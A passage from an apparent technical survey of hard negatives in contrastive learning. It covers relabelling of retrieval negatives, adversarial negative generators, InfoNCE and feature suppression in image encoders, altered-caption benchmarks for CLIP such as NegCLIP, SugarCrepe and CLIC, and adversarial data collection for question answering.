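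The language models made mistakes too. On 670 query–passage pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One question asked which of two named magazines was about food, and GPT-4o marked passages about other food magazines as relevant. The original labels could also be wrong. One question asked when the leading professional ice hockey league was established. The passage labelled as relevant gave 1997, the year one of the league's teams was established, while a supposed negative gave the correct year, 1917.

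Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, made the check more specific. A language model copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, if there is one, and ranks these extracts. *ARHN* relabels a negative as a positive if its extract ranks above that of the labelled positive, removes it from training if it contains an answer but ranks lower, and keeps it as a negative if it contains no answer. With E5, this raised the BEIR average from 0.508 to 0.521. Relabelling alone gave 0.511 and removal alone gave 0.510. A simpler rule that compared each negative's relevance score with the positive's also gave 0.511.

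These figures are for Qwen3-32B as the labelling model. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the average fell to 0.501, which is worse than leaving the data unchanged. The smaller model relabelled 31% of the negatives and dropped 39%, while the larger one relabelled 16% and dropped 22%. The smaller model probably dropped many useful hard negatives and added wrong positives. Even the larger model had a kappa of only 0.373 with human judges, so a labelling model can improve the data despite making mistakes, but not if it makes too many.

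### Negatives that another model proposes

Mining picks the top wrong results by a fixed rule. In *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation*, Bose, Ling and Cao (2018) instead trained a generator to pick wrong answers. They tried it on several tasks, including predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". Given the first two parts of a fact, the generator proposes a wrong third part, such as "Spain". Its reward is the learner's loss, so it learns to propose the wrong answers that produce the highest loss. The generator can only choose from a fixed list of entities.

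As one of several safeguards, the method still draws some negatives from the ordinary random sampler. If the generator keeps proposing the same few entities, the learner soon masters them, and the generator can't find better ones because it learns only from its own proposals. The random negatives let training continue when this happens.

To prevent the collapse, Bose and colleagues also penalise the generator when its choices are too concentrated, meaning that their entropy falls below log k, the entropy of an even choice among k entities. In their knowledge-graph experiments, every version with this penalty clearly beat the versions without it.

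The last safeguard deals with false negatives, which a generator can easily learn to produce because true facts are hard for the learner to reject. The method looks up each proposal in the training data before using it. If the proposal is a known fact, the learner ignores it and the generator receives a large penalty. But the lookup misses true facts that are not in the training data, and those are what the learner is supposed to predict.

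On WN18, a graph of relations between words, the adversary raised MRR from 0.527 to 0.792. The share of correct answers in the top ten hardly changed, from 94.7% to 94.5%. The adversary therefore mainly improved the order of the top results, which fits Zhan and colleagues' account of hard negatives. But a better model could matter more than better negatives, since another model, ComplEx, reached an MRR of 0.941 without the adversary.

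The gains elsewhere were mixed. Accuracy at predicting which concepts are more general than others rose from 90.6% to 92.0%. Bose and colleagues also trained word representations from scratch, and the adversary greatly improved how well these matched human judgements of similarity. Adding random negatives to the adversarial ones to guard against collapse raised the score on rare words from 29.96 to 32.71 but lowered it on a more general set from 58.05 to 55.00.

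A language model can also write any number of new negatives, and these could be very close to the query without being relevant. So far the results have been disappointing. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) reports that written negatives gave worse retrieval on BEIR than negatives mined with BM25 or a cross-encoder. The written negatives covered a much narrower range of similarity to the query, and larger language models didn't reliably write better ones.

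*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) also finds that adding negatives written by a language model often makes retrieval worse, and identifies two causes. The language model tends to write generic or off-topic text, which teaches the retriever little. The retriever can also learn to recognise these negatives by their artifacts instead of judging relevance, and could then reject relevant pages written by a machine.

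## Contrastive learning of image features

Search models are trained on passages that people have marked as relevant, but contrastive learning on photographs usually has no such labels. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, in the hope that the embedding will be useful for tasks nobody specified during training. To measure this, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its embeddings of labeled images. Most of the accuracies below come from that test.

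### The InfoNCE loss

A computer crops and recolours a photograph at random, twice, to produce two views of it. One view is the anchor and the other is the positive, while views of other photographs are the negatives. Every embedding has length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Write s⁺ for the anchor's similarity to the positive and sᵢ⁻ for its similarity to the i-th negative. The InfoNCE loss is

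L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ].

This is the dense retriever's loss with a temperature τ added. The numerator grows as the two views of the photograph move closer together, and the sum grows as other photographs move closer to the anchor.

The temperature τ controls how much the most similar negatives dominate the gradient. If two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, the gradient on the first is 2.7 times as large as on the second when τ is 0.5, and 148 times as large when τ is 0.1.

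The training labels record only which photograph a view came from, so any cue that distinguishes photographs will lower the loss. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) explains that colour is one such cue. Two crops of the same photograph mostly share a mix of colours that differs from those of other photographs. Without the random recolouring, an encoder could do most of the task using colour alone.

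### Drawing harder negatives

As in search, the encoder learns little from random negatives. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) favours negatives that the encoder currently places near the anchor. A photograph with similarity s to the anchor is sampled with probability proportional to exp(βs/τ), where β is the hardness parameter. At β = 0 the negatives are random. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2, a photograph with a similarity of 0.6 is 7.4 times as likely to be the negative as one at 0.1. In practice the method reweights the negatives already in the batch, which takes no extra computation.

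Some of the most similar photographs will be false negatives, meaning they show the same kind of object as the anchor. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of their contribution. Suppose one photograph in ten belongs to the anchor's class, the average of exp(s/τ) over all the hard negatives is 3, and the average over those from the anchor's class is 6. The corrected average is (3 − 0.1 × 6)/0.9 ≈ 2.67. Without labels, the method has to estimate the second average from other views of the anchor, so the correction is approximate.

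With 510 negatives per anchor, this method beat SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 7.3 points on STL10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet it raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.0%, while the correction without hard sampling reached 53.7%. On CIFAR-10 it gave no gain when the number of negatives was large.

Later evidence is mixed. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports that earlier studies achieved significant improvements with hard negatives made by blending embeddings. But in *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025), one such method scored 74.4% on 100 ImageNet classes and random negatives scored 74.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

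Robinson and colleagues also prove that, as β grows, their loss approaches the loss under an adversary who always picks the most similar photograph of a different class. Against that adversary, the best encoder places each class at a single point and the classes as far apart as possible. This arrangement would be ideal for classification, but the proof assumes that every positive shares the anchor's class and no negative does. In experiments without labels, increasing β did not always help. When the researchers used labels to choose the positives, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off.

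### Colour, shape and texture

An encoder that names objects more accurately may still have lost other information that a later task might need. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied which features of an image, such as colour or shape, an encoder retains after training. An encoder *suppresses* a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. It *distinguishes* a feature if the embeddings for different values never overlap.

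Their Proposition 1 splits the loss with an unlimited number of negatives into two parts. One is smallest when both views of a photograph have the same embedding, and the other is smallest when the embeddings of different photographs are spread evenly over the sphere.

Suppose that colour and shape are independent, that each corresponds to a random point on a circle, and that cropping changes neither. An encoder that outputs only the colour point minimises both parts of the loss, since the two views have the same colour and the colours are evenly spread. An encoder that outputs only the shape point does equally well. Proposition 1 generalises this to any features that are independent and evenly distributed. For each feature, one encoder that minimises the loss distinguishes it and another suppresses it. Minimising the loss further therefore can't determine which features the encoder keeps.

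The researchers then trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on the digits and more on the objects in the photographs.

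With a high temperature or a small β, the encoder represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Making the negatives harder, by lowering the temperature or raising β, improved its representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Colour is the easy feature, because a linear classifier can predict it quite accurately from the embeddings of an untrained encoder.

Proposition 2 explains the reversal. Suppose the anchor, the positive and all the negatives always have the same colour. To minimise the loss, the encoder must spread the red images evenly over the whole sphere and do the same with the blue ones. Red and blue images then have the same distribution of embeddings, which is the definition of suppressing colour. In general, the encoder suppresses any feature that the positives and negatives always share. If an encoder relies on colour, its hardest negatives will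 mostly match the anchor in colour, so training on them tends to make it use shape and suppress colour. Real hard negatives match only approximately, so we should expect the encoder to lose only some of the colour information.

In the two-feature example at the start, the cue was irrelevant by definition, so a learner lost nothing by ignoring it. With images, a cue's relevance depends on the task. Colour is a shortcut for recognising objects but essential for judging whether fruit is ripe. Hard negatives therefore help here only if they push the encoder towards features the later task needs.

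*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a newer method that reduces suppression by taking negatives from the anchor's own cluster of similar examples. This method could have the same problem, because by Proposition 2 it should tend to suppress whatever features the members of a cluster share.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Robinson and colleagues' 2021 paper proposes *implicit feature modification* to avoid this trade between features. An adversary may move the embedding of the positive and of each negative by a distance of up to ε, in whichever direction most increases the loss. Write v for the anchor's embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's embedding is the negative's softmax probability times v/τ, so it always points along v. For the positive it points the opposite way. The adversary's best move is therefore to add εv to each negative and subtract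 εv from the positive. Because v has length 1, this raises every sᵢ⁻ by ε and lowers s⁺ by ε:

L_ε = −log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / (exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ exp((sᵢ⁻ + ε)/τ)) ].

Training minimises the average of L and L_ε. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9, the two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5, then an ε of 0.1 lowers the positive's probability from 0.57 to 0.47.

The researchers describe the adversary as removing the features that the encoder currently uses, which forces it to find others, while the original loss preserves what it has already learned. The formula can also be read more simply. It multiplies every negative's term by the same factor, which leaves their relative weights unchanged and requires the positive to outscore them by an additional 2ε. Unlike hard sampling, the method doesn't concentrate training on images that share the encoder's current features,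 which may be why it avoids the trade-off.

On Trifeature, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε. AdCo, an adversarial method that learns one set of negatives for all anchors, scored 78.9% in the same test. Across eight runs on other image datasets, the perturbed loss alone averaged 76.0% and the original loss averaged 75.9%. Combining the two did better than either. On lung scans, the largest gain was in predicting a measure of breathing capacity, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Some of the improvements on other outcomes were not statistically significant.

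### Difficult examples without labels

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that images near the boundary between two classes, such as a cat that looks like a dog, make the encoder worse. Their theory treats contrastive learning as a way of clustering images by similarity. Two images of the same class have similarity a, and two of different classes usually have a lower similarity b. Two difficult images of different classes have similarity c, which lies between b and a. With r + 1 classes, n augmented images per class and n_d difficult ones among them, the classification error is at most 4δ/(1 − λ) + 8δ, where δ is the error in recovering an image's label from an augmented view and

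λ = [(1 − a) + r(c − b)] / [(1 − a) + na + nrb + n_d r(c − b)].

Difficult images raise λ, which weakens the guarantee. Removing them lowers λ but leaves fewer images, so the guarantee improves only if few images are difficult or c is well above b.

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. When Zhang and colleagues added difficult images to CIFAR-10 by blending pairs of photographs, accuracy fell from 88.3% with no blends to 86.2% with 30% blends. Over the same range, λ rose from 0.0000293 to 0.0000372, which raises the bound on the error by less than a thousandth of one percent.

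They also compared two ways of treating difficult pairs in ordinary datasets.

| Treatment of difficult pairs | CIFAR-10, % | CIFAR-100, % | STL-10, % | Tiny ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.26 | 59.95 | 75.98 | 69.58 |
| Ignore them | 89.03 | 60.31 | 76.10 | 71.06 |
| Give them more weight | 89.24 | 61.67 | 76.62 | 78.52 |

Ignoring the difficult pairs helped a little, and on the full ImageNet it raised accuracy only from 37.62% to 37.79%. Giving them more weight helped more on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. The rule for selecting difficult pairs is also loose. Within each batch, it picks pairs whose similarity falls in a middle band, which on CIFAR-100 runs from the top 1.3% of pairs to the top 50%, so nearly half of all pairs count as difficult. The most similar pairs, which are presumed to be from the same class, stay in training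 as negatives.

In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) traced the harm to those same-class pairs. They ranked the negatives for each ImageNet anchor by difficulty. Training on only the hardest 5% came within 0.7 points of the accuracy reached with all negatives, while training on the other 95% fell about 5 points short. At a low temperature, accuracy was 64.78% with all negatives and 66.25% without the hardest 0.1%. Removing only those in the hardest 0.1% that shared the anchor's class gave 66.43%, while removing only those from other classes gave 63.69%, so even the hardest negatives were useful when they were true negatives.

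*Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest result in favour of hard negatives. Random negatives on CIFAR-100 led to *dimensional collapse*, in which the average embeddings of the classes differ along only a few directions. Moderately hard negatives (β = 5 or 10) reduced the collapse and raised accuracy by more than 40 points. Even in the runs they call unsupervised, though, Jiang and colleagues used labels to draw each positive from the anchor's class. When they instead paired two views of the same photograph, hard negatives still reduced the collapse, but no level of hardness produced the ideal arrangement, with each class at one point and all classes equally far apart.

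Another of their experiments separates the effects of hardness and labels. They took an encoder that had nearly reached the ideal arrangement and trained it further with β = 30. The encoder kept the arrangement when the negatives came only from other classes, but lost it when they could also come from the anchor's class. Very hard negatives thus seem safe when labels guarantee that they are true negatives, and risky otherwise.

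### Learning without negatives

An encoder trained only on positive pairs can make the two views match by giving every image the same embedding. Negatives prevent this collapse, but BYOL, introduced by Grill and colleagues, avoids it without them. One network takes one view of a photograph and predicts the embedding that a second network gives to the other view. The second network's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same type of encoder.

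*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) also removed the averaged network. Its method, SimSiam, uses one encoder for both views and treats the embedding it has to predict as a constant when computing the gradient. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after a short training run. When the embedding was not treated as a constant, training collapsed and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance.

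More negatives aren't always better for contrastive methods either. Mitrovic, McWilliams and Rey (2020) found in *Less can be more in contrastive learning* that accuracy fell as the number of negatives rose for a fixed batch size.

BYOL also relies less on the colour shortcut than SimCLR. When Grill and colleagues stopped recolouring the views, BYOL lost 9.1 points and SimCLR lost 22.2. With random crops as the only alteration, BYOL lost 13.1 points but still scored 59.4%, compared with 40.3% for SimCLR. They argue that colour alone is enough to tell an anchor from most negatives, so SimCLR's training does little to make it retain anything else, whereas BYOL improves its predictions by keeping any information that the second network's embeddings contain. BYOL's losses suggest that removing the negatives weakened the shortcut without eliminating it. Adding negatives back to BYOL lowered its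 accuracy until the researchers retuned the temperature, after which it matched the version without negatives.

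## Image captions altered to be wrong

CLIP applies contrastive learning to photographs and their captions, with one encoder for images and another for text. An image's own caption is the positive, and the other captions in the batch are the negatives. The words in a caption, regardless of their order, are usually enough to identify the match, just as a mix of colours was often enough to match two views of a photograph.

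Suppose a photograph shows a horse eating grass, and the other captions in the batch describe a bathroom, a tennis match and a plate of food. An encoder that only detects "horse" and "grass" will match the photograph to the right caption, so the batch doesn't penalise it for treating "the grass is eating the horse" as the same caption.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, had models choose between a correct caption and one with two of its parts exchanged. CLIP was right 63% of the time when the exchange reversed a relation, such as the one between the horse and the grass, and 62% when it moved adjectives, as in "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would give 50%. The usual tests had missed this because models can do well on them without using word order. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption,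 most models became only slightly worse at matching captions to images. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same behaviour in the larger versions of CLIP and of a similar model, SigLIP.

### NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' remedy, NegCLIP, fine-tunes CLIP on COCO with an altered copy of every caption as an extra negative. A program makes each copy by swapping two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other matching parts of the caption. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". NegCLIP also adds similar photographs to each batch.

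The altered captions join the other negatives in the contrastive loss. An encoder that ignores word order gives a caption and its altered copy the same similarity to the image. The correct caption's probability then can't exceed one half, so the loss can't fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69. To lower the loss further, the encoder has to distinguish the two captions, but it can do so without checking which one fits the image.

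In the original tests, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on adjectives. It rose from 46% to 86% when the model had to pick the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions of it.

### Tests that a blind model could pass

Captions altered by a simple program are often implausible or ungrammatical, so a model can identify them without using the image. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two text-only programs, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks its grammar. Choosing the higher-rated caption beat the best of 17 pretrained CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from earlier benchmarks.

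Hsieh and colleagues then built a cleaner benchmark, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 wrong captions. They used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible captions. For an image of a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the older method had produced a caption about a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT's caption put the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. People then removed any ChatGPT caption that was still true of its image.

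Finally, the researchers measured how much more plausible and grammatical each correct caption was than its wrong partner, and removed pairs to balance the differences. If the correct caption rated higher by some amount in 300 pairs and the wrong one rated higher by the same amount in 100, they kept 100 of each. The two blind programs then scored between 49% and 50%. Other artifacts could remain, since this step balances only those two ratings.

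The table compares accuracy on captions altered in the older way with accuracy on SugarCrepe. All the fine-tuning used COCO, which also supplied the test images.

| Model | Older, word replaced, % | Older, words swapped, % | SugarCrepe, word replaced, % | SugarCrepe, words swapped, % | SugarCrepe, detail added, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.7 | 71.6 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 77.1 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
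| NegCLIP | 85.7 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 75.3 | 87.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with replaced-word negatives | 94.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| People | 95.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

NegCLIP outscored ordinary fine-tuning by 25.5 points on the older swapped captions but by only 4.5 on SugarCrepe's. For captions with replaced words, its lead fell from 8.7 points on the older captions to 0.6 on SugarCrepe's. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used no altered captions, accounted for most of NegCLIP's improvement over CLIP on SugarCrepe.

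Negation gives the clearest example of a shortcut. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned one model on wrong captions made by inserting words such as "no" and "not". Its accuracy on such captions was 99.5%, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but none of its SugarCrepe scores rose by more than 0.3 points. The model had probably learned that a caption containing "not" is wrong. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that some models collapse after fine-tuning on synthetic negations and start to match text with unrelated images.

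### Gains that survive cleaner tests

Still, some of the improvement is real. The model trained on replaced-word negatives scored 3.5 to 4.6 points higher than an ordinarily fine-tuned model on all three parts of SugarCrepe. In smaller networks trained from scratch, adding swapped captions to the training data raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 60.3% to 68.4%.

Rösch, Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples*, provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned CLIP with captions in which they had replaced a colour, an object, a size or a location, such as "large" for "small". For the test, annotators used an image generator to change one detail of a photograph, such as turning a red fire hydrant yellow, and wrote a caption for the result. A model passes if it scores each caption as a better fit for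 its own image than for the other one.

Each comparison holds the caption fixed and changes the image, so noticing an odd caption doesn't help. A general preference for unedited photographs doesn't help either, because the model has to choose the edited one when given its caption. After three passes through the training data, training with one altered caption per image raised accuracy on sizes from the 30% achieved by ordinary fine-tuning to 60%. Accuracy on colours rose from 83% to 90%, but on objects only from 87% to 88%. General image search got slightly worse, by at most about four points with one altered caption. These models seem to have learned something about what size and colour words refer to in an image, but the test didn't include harmless rewordings, such as "big" for "large".

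### Rejecting correct rewordings

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on small edits that leave a caption correct, which it calls *hard positives*. If the original is "cutting board next to pan", then "cutting board far from pan" is a hard negative and "cutting board near pan" is a hard positive. A model passes only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. If the wrong caption falls between the two correct ones, the model has treated differently two descriptions that mean the same thing, and the paper calls this *brittleness*. Guessing would give 33% on each measure.

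These are the results for replaced words. DAC-LLM is an earlier method that combines altered captions with detailed descriptions written by a language model. Kamath and colleagues trained the last three models themselves.

| Model | Original caption beats wrong one, % | Both correct captions beat wrong one, % | Brittleness, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
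| CLIP with hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP with hard positives | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP with both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |

DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrinks from 26 points to 2 when the test also includes correct rewordings. On average, DAC-LLM scored the original captions 0.160, the wrong edits 0.134 and the correct rewordings 0.131, so it penalized correct rewordings slightly more than wrong edits.

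Every edited caption in training is wrong, so the rule "fits the image and looks unedited" agrees with all the data until someone adds a correct edited caption. This rule resembles "C and S" in the two-feature example, which negatives alone could not rule out.

Kamath and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their claim that over-sensitivity carries over from one type of edit to another. Such a carry-over would suggest that the models had learned to detect edits in general. Models trained on replaced words had an average brittleness of 23.2% on swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP, while models trained on swaps were less brittle than CLIP on replaced words. The harm from training on hard negatives also varies by method. Most of the models trained this way still beat CLIP on the stricter test, though by much less than on the old test.

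Kamath and colleagues had a language model write a correct rewording, or "hard positive", of each of 591,753 captions. Training on these alone made the model too tolerant, and its accuracy on the original test fell below CLIP's. Training on both hard positives and wrong captions gave the best result on the stricter test. On swapped phrases, though, adding hard positives to the wrong captions raised accuracy only from 60.5% to 61.1%. Training on one type of rewording also did little for the other type.

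*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a second correct caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe examples. One image has the correct captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The wrong caption, "A tractor and two boats far from the water", shares far more words with the first correct caption than the second correct caption does. As in Kamath and colleagues' test, a model must score both correct captions above the wrong one. A separate test removes the image and checks whether the text encoder places the two correct captions closer to each other than to the wrong one.

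### Hard negatives with varied positives

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) keeps the hard negatives but adds varied positives. Its method, CLIC, places two random photographs side by side and joins sentences from their captions. To make the negative, it swaps a word in one sentence with a word in the other. If one photograph shows a horse eating grass and the other a dog chasing a cat, the negative might be "The horse is chasing the cat. The dog is eating the grass."

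Swapping words between the captions of two photographs produces fewer false negatives than swapping words within one caption, which can turn "a black and gray backpack" into "a gray and black backpack", a description that is still correct. CLIC also gives each joined image four correct captions. Two contain the same sentences in opposite orders, and the other two use different sentences about the same photographs. CLIC trains only the text encoder, and every second training step uses single images and the ordinary loss.

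| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced, % | SugarCrepe, swapped, % | SugarCrepe++, replaced, % | SugarCrepe++, swapped, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.5 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 85.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 56.4 | 60.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| CLIC | 84.0 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

DAC-LLM has the best SugarCrepe score on replaced words, but does much worse than the original CLIP on SugarCrepe++ and no better than guessing on the swaps. It also loses 12 points at naming objects in ImageNet photographs. CLIC scores slightly lower than NegCLIP on SugarCrepe but higher on SugarCrepe++, and loses less than two points on ImageNet. It is also better than CLIP at finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption.

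Peleg and colleagues added the parts of CLIC one at a time. Adding the hard negative to ordinary fine-tuning on joined images raised the SugarCrepe++ score on swaps from 49.3% to 53.7% but lowered the score on replaced words from 69.8% to 68.7%. Adding the extra positives then raised these scores to 59.0% and 74.2%, but made the text encoder worse at comparing captions without an image. On that test, the finished model scores about the same as CLIP and far below NegCLIP.

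### Training without altered captions

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Hard Negatives Required* that altered captions are unnecessary if training captions are short enough. A long caption mentions so many things that its individual words identify the image, regardless of how they combine. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, because many photographs contain a couch and something else that is red.

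C2LIP fine-tunes SigLIP. A program extracts the noun phrases from each caption, and two extra losses train the model to match each phrase with the whole image and with the parts of the image most relevant to it. The method still uses ordinary negatives, which are phrases from other images, but makes them harder. Because both the positives and the negatives come from unedited captions, the model has no traces of editing to detect.

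Pham and colleagues tested CLIC and C2LIP with image encoders of the same size. The captions-only columns give the results of the test without an image.

| Model | SugarCrepe++, replaced, % | SugarCrepe++, swapped, % | Captions only, replaced, % | Captions only, swapped, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.1 | 43.8 | 60.2 | 23.9 | 68.4 |
| CLIC, starting from CLIP | 76.6 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 27.0 | 66.6 |
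| SigLIP | 73.8 | 48.0 | 62.8 | 34.7 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 | 49.8 | 67.9 | 36.6 | 75.9 |
| C2LIP, starting from SigLIP | 79.7 | 55.2 | 75.3 | 44.2 | 73.5 |

C2LIP scores higher on everything except the swap test that includes an image, but it also started from a better model. CLIC gained more over its own starting model on swaps (15.2 points against 7.2) and slightly more on replaced words, and it lost less on ImageNet. C2LIP did better at comparing captions, where CLIC made little progress. CLIP's low starting point can't fully explain CLIC's gain on swaps, because Peleg and colleagues also applied the method to CLIPS, a much stronger model, and raised its swap score from 60.6% to 75.1%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.2%.

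Systems that answer questions about images often take only the image encoder from a model like CLIP. C2LIP has a practical advantage over CLIC for these systems, because CLIC leaves that encoder unchanged. One such system improved its average on SugarCrepe++ from 68.1% to 69.7% when C2LIP's encoder replaced SigLIP's.

Altered captions still seem worth using alongside varied correct ones, at least for telling which of two similar captions fits an image. But Pham and colleagues didn't try adding altered captions to C2LIP, and Peleg and colleagues didn't try CLIC's extra positives without them. The closest to a direct test is Kamath and colleagues' experiment on replaced words, where adding hard negatives to hard positives raised accuracy on the stricter test from 49.8% to 58.0%.

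## Examples people write to fool a classifier

A program made most of the altered captions, and training treated every altered caption as wrong, so a model could do well by detecting the edits. People can instead write difficult examples and give each one its correct label. In *adversarial data collection*, a writer tries to find examples that a model gets wrong, entering each one and seeing how the model responds. Other people usually check the labels.

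The resulting datasets contain hard examples of every label, not just negatives. If a model rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar layout, a writer can submit one of those answers as a positive. The two-feature example required such a positive. Careful labelling also prevents most false negatives, and the labels don't record who wrote an example. If the results are still disappointing, the most likely cause is the choice of examples.

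### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method in a randomised experiment. In the task, a model reads the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and marks the words that answer a question. They assigned each crowdworker to write questions that would fool the language model BERT, questions that would fool another language model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. Everyone received the same base pay, and a worker whose questions all fooled the model could double it. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions about 10,000 passages.

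The final training sets were much smaller. If, for example, two of the five questions that a worker wrote about a passage fooled BERT, Kaushik and colleagues put those two in one training set. They put two questions picked at random from the BERT group's five, whether or not they had fooled it, in a second set, and two from the group with no model in a third. Each of these sets had about 11,300 questions. Three more sets, built the same way with ELECTRA in place of BERT, had about 14,600 each. They then fine-tuned BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on every set, ten times each.

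The table shows how often RoBERTa's answer matched the correct one exactly after training on the three BERT sets. DROP is a dataset of questions that often need arithmetic, and it was also collected adversarially. The last row is a plain average.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT, % | Trained on random questions from the same writers, % | Trained on ordinary questions, % |
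|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Older set written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Eleven other outside datasets | 38.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 |

Training on adversarial data helped on adversarial tests and hurt on most others. The pattern was stronger for BERT, which did significantly better on nine of the twelve outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones. The gap was more than ten points on six of them. Adversarial data did not help on every adversarial test, though. ELECTRA models trained on questions written to fool ELECTRA did no better on the older adversarial sets than models trained on ordinary questions.

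Mixing the new questions with older data didn't remove the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the 12 outside datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7%, and adding the random selection from the BERT group raised it to 47.0%. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2%.

Kaushik and colleagues attribute the results to the questions people chose to ask. These are the counts of the questions' opening words in the validation sets, which had 1,130 questions each and were separate from the test sets.

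| First word | Fooled BERT | Random, same writers | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |

BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to avoid them. Some turned to arithmetic. Of 100 questions picked at random from the BERT group, 18 needed numerical reasoning, compared with seven of 100 ordinary questions, which may be why adversarial data helped on DROP. The ELECTRA group showed no increase, so the skew depends on which model people are trying to fool. A few writers ignored their instructions and asked questions about the passage itself, such as which number in it was one digit less than the largest.

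Even if each of these questions has a correct answer, the collection can cover the task badly. Keeping only the successful questions made the skew worse, which fits the lower scores in the first column of the results. Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking writers to edit existing questions instead of inventing new ones, which should keep the mix of topics closer to the original.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

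Kaushik and colleagues did not update their models while collecting questions. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake, and writers who are paid for each success mostly use whichever kind is easiest to trigger. One round will produce many examples of that kind and few of the other nine. If the researchers retrain the model on these examples, that kind of mistake becomes harder to trigger and the writers have to find another. After enough rounds, the examples might cover all ten.

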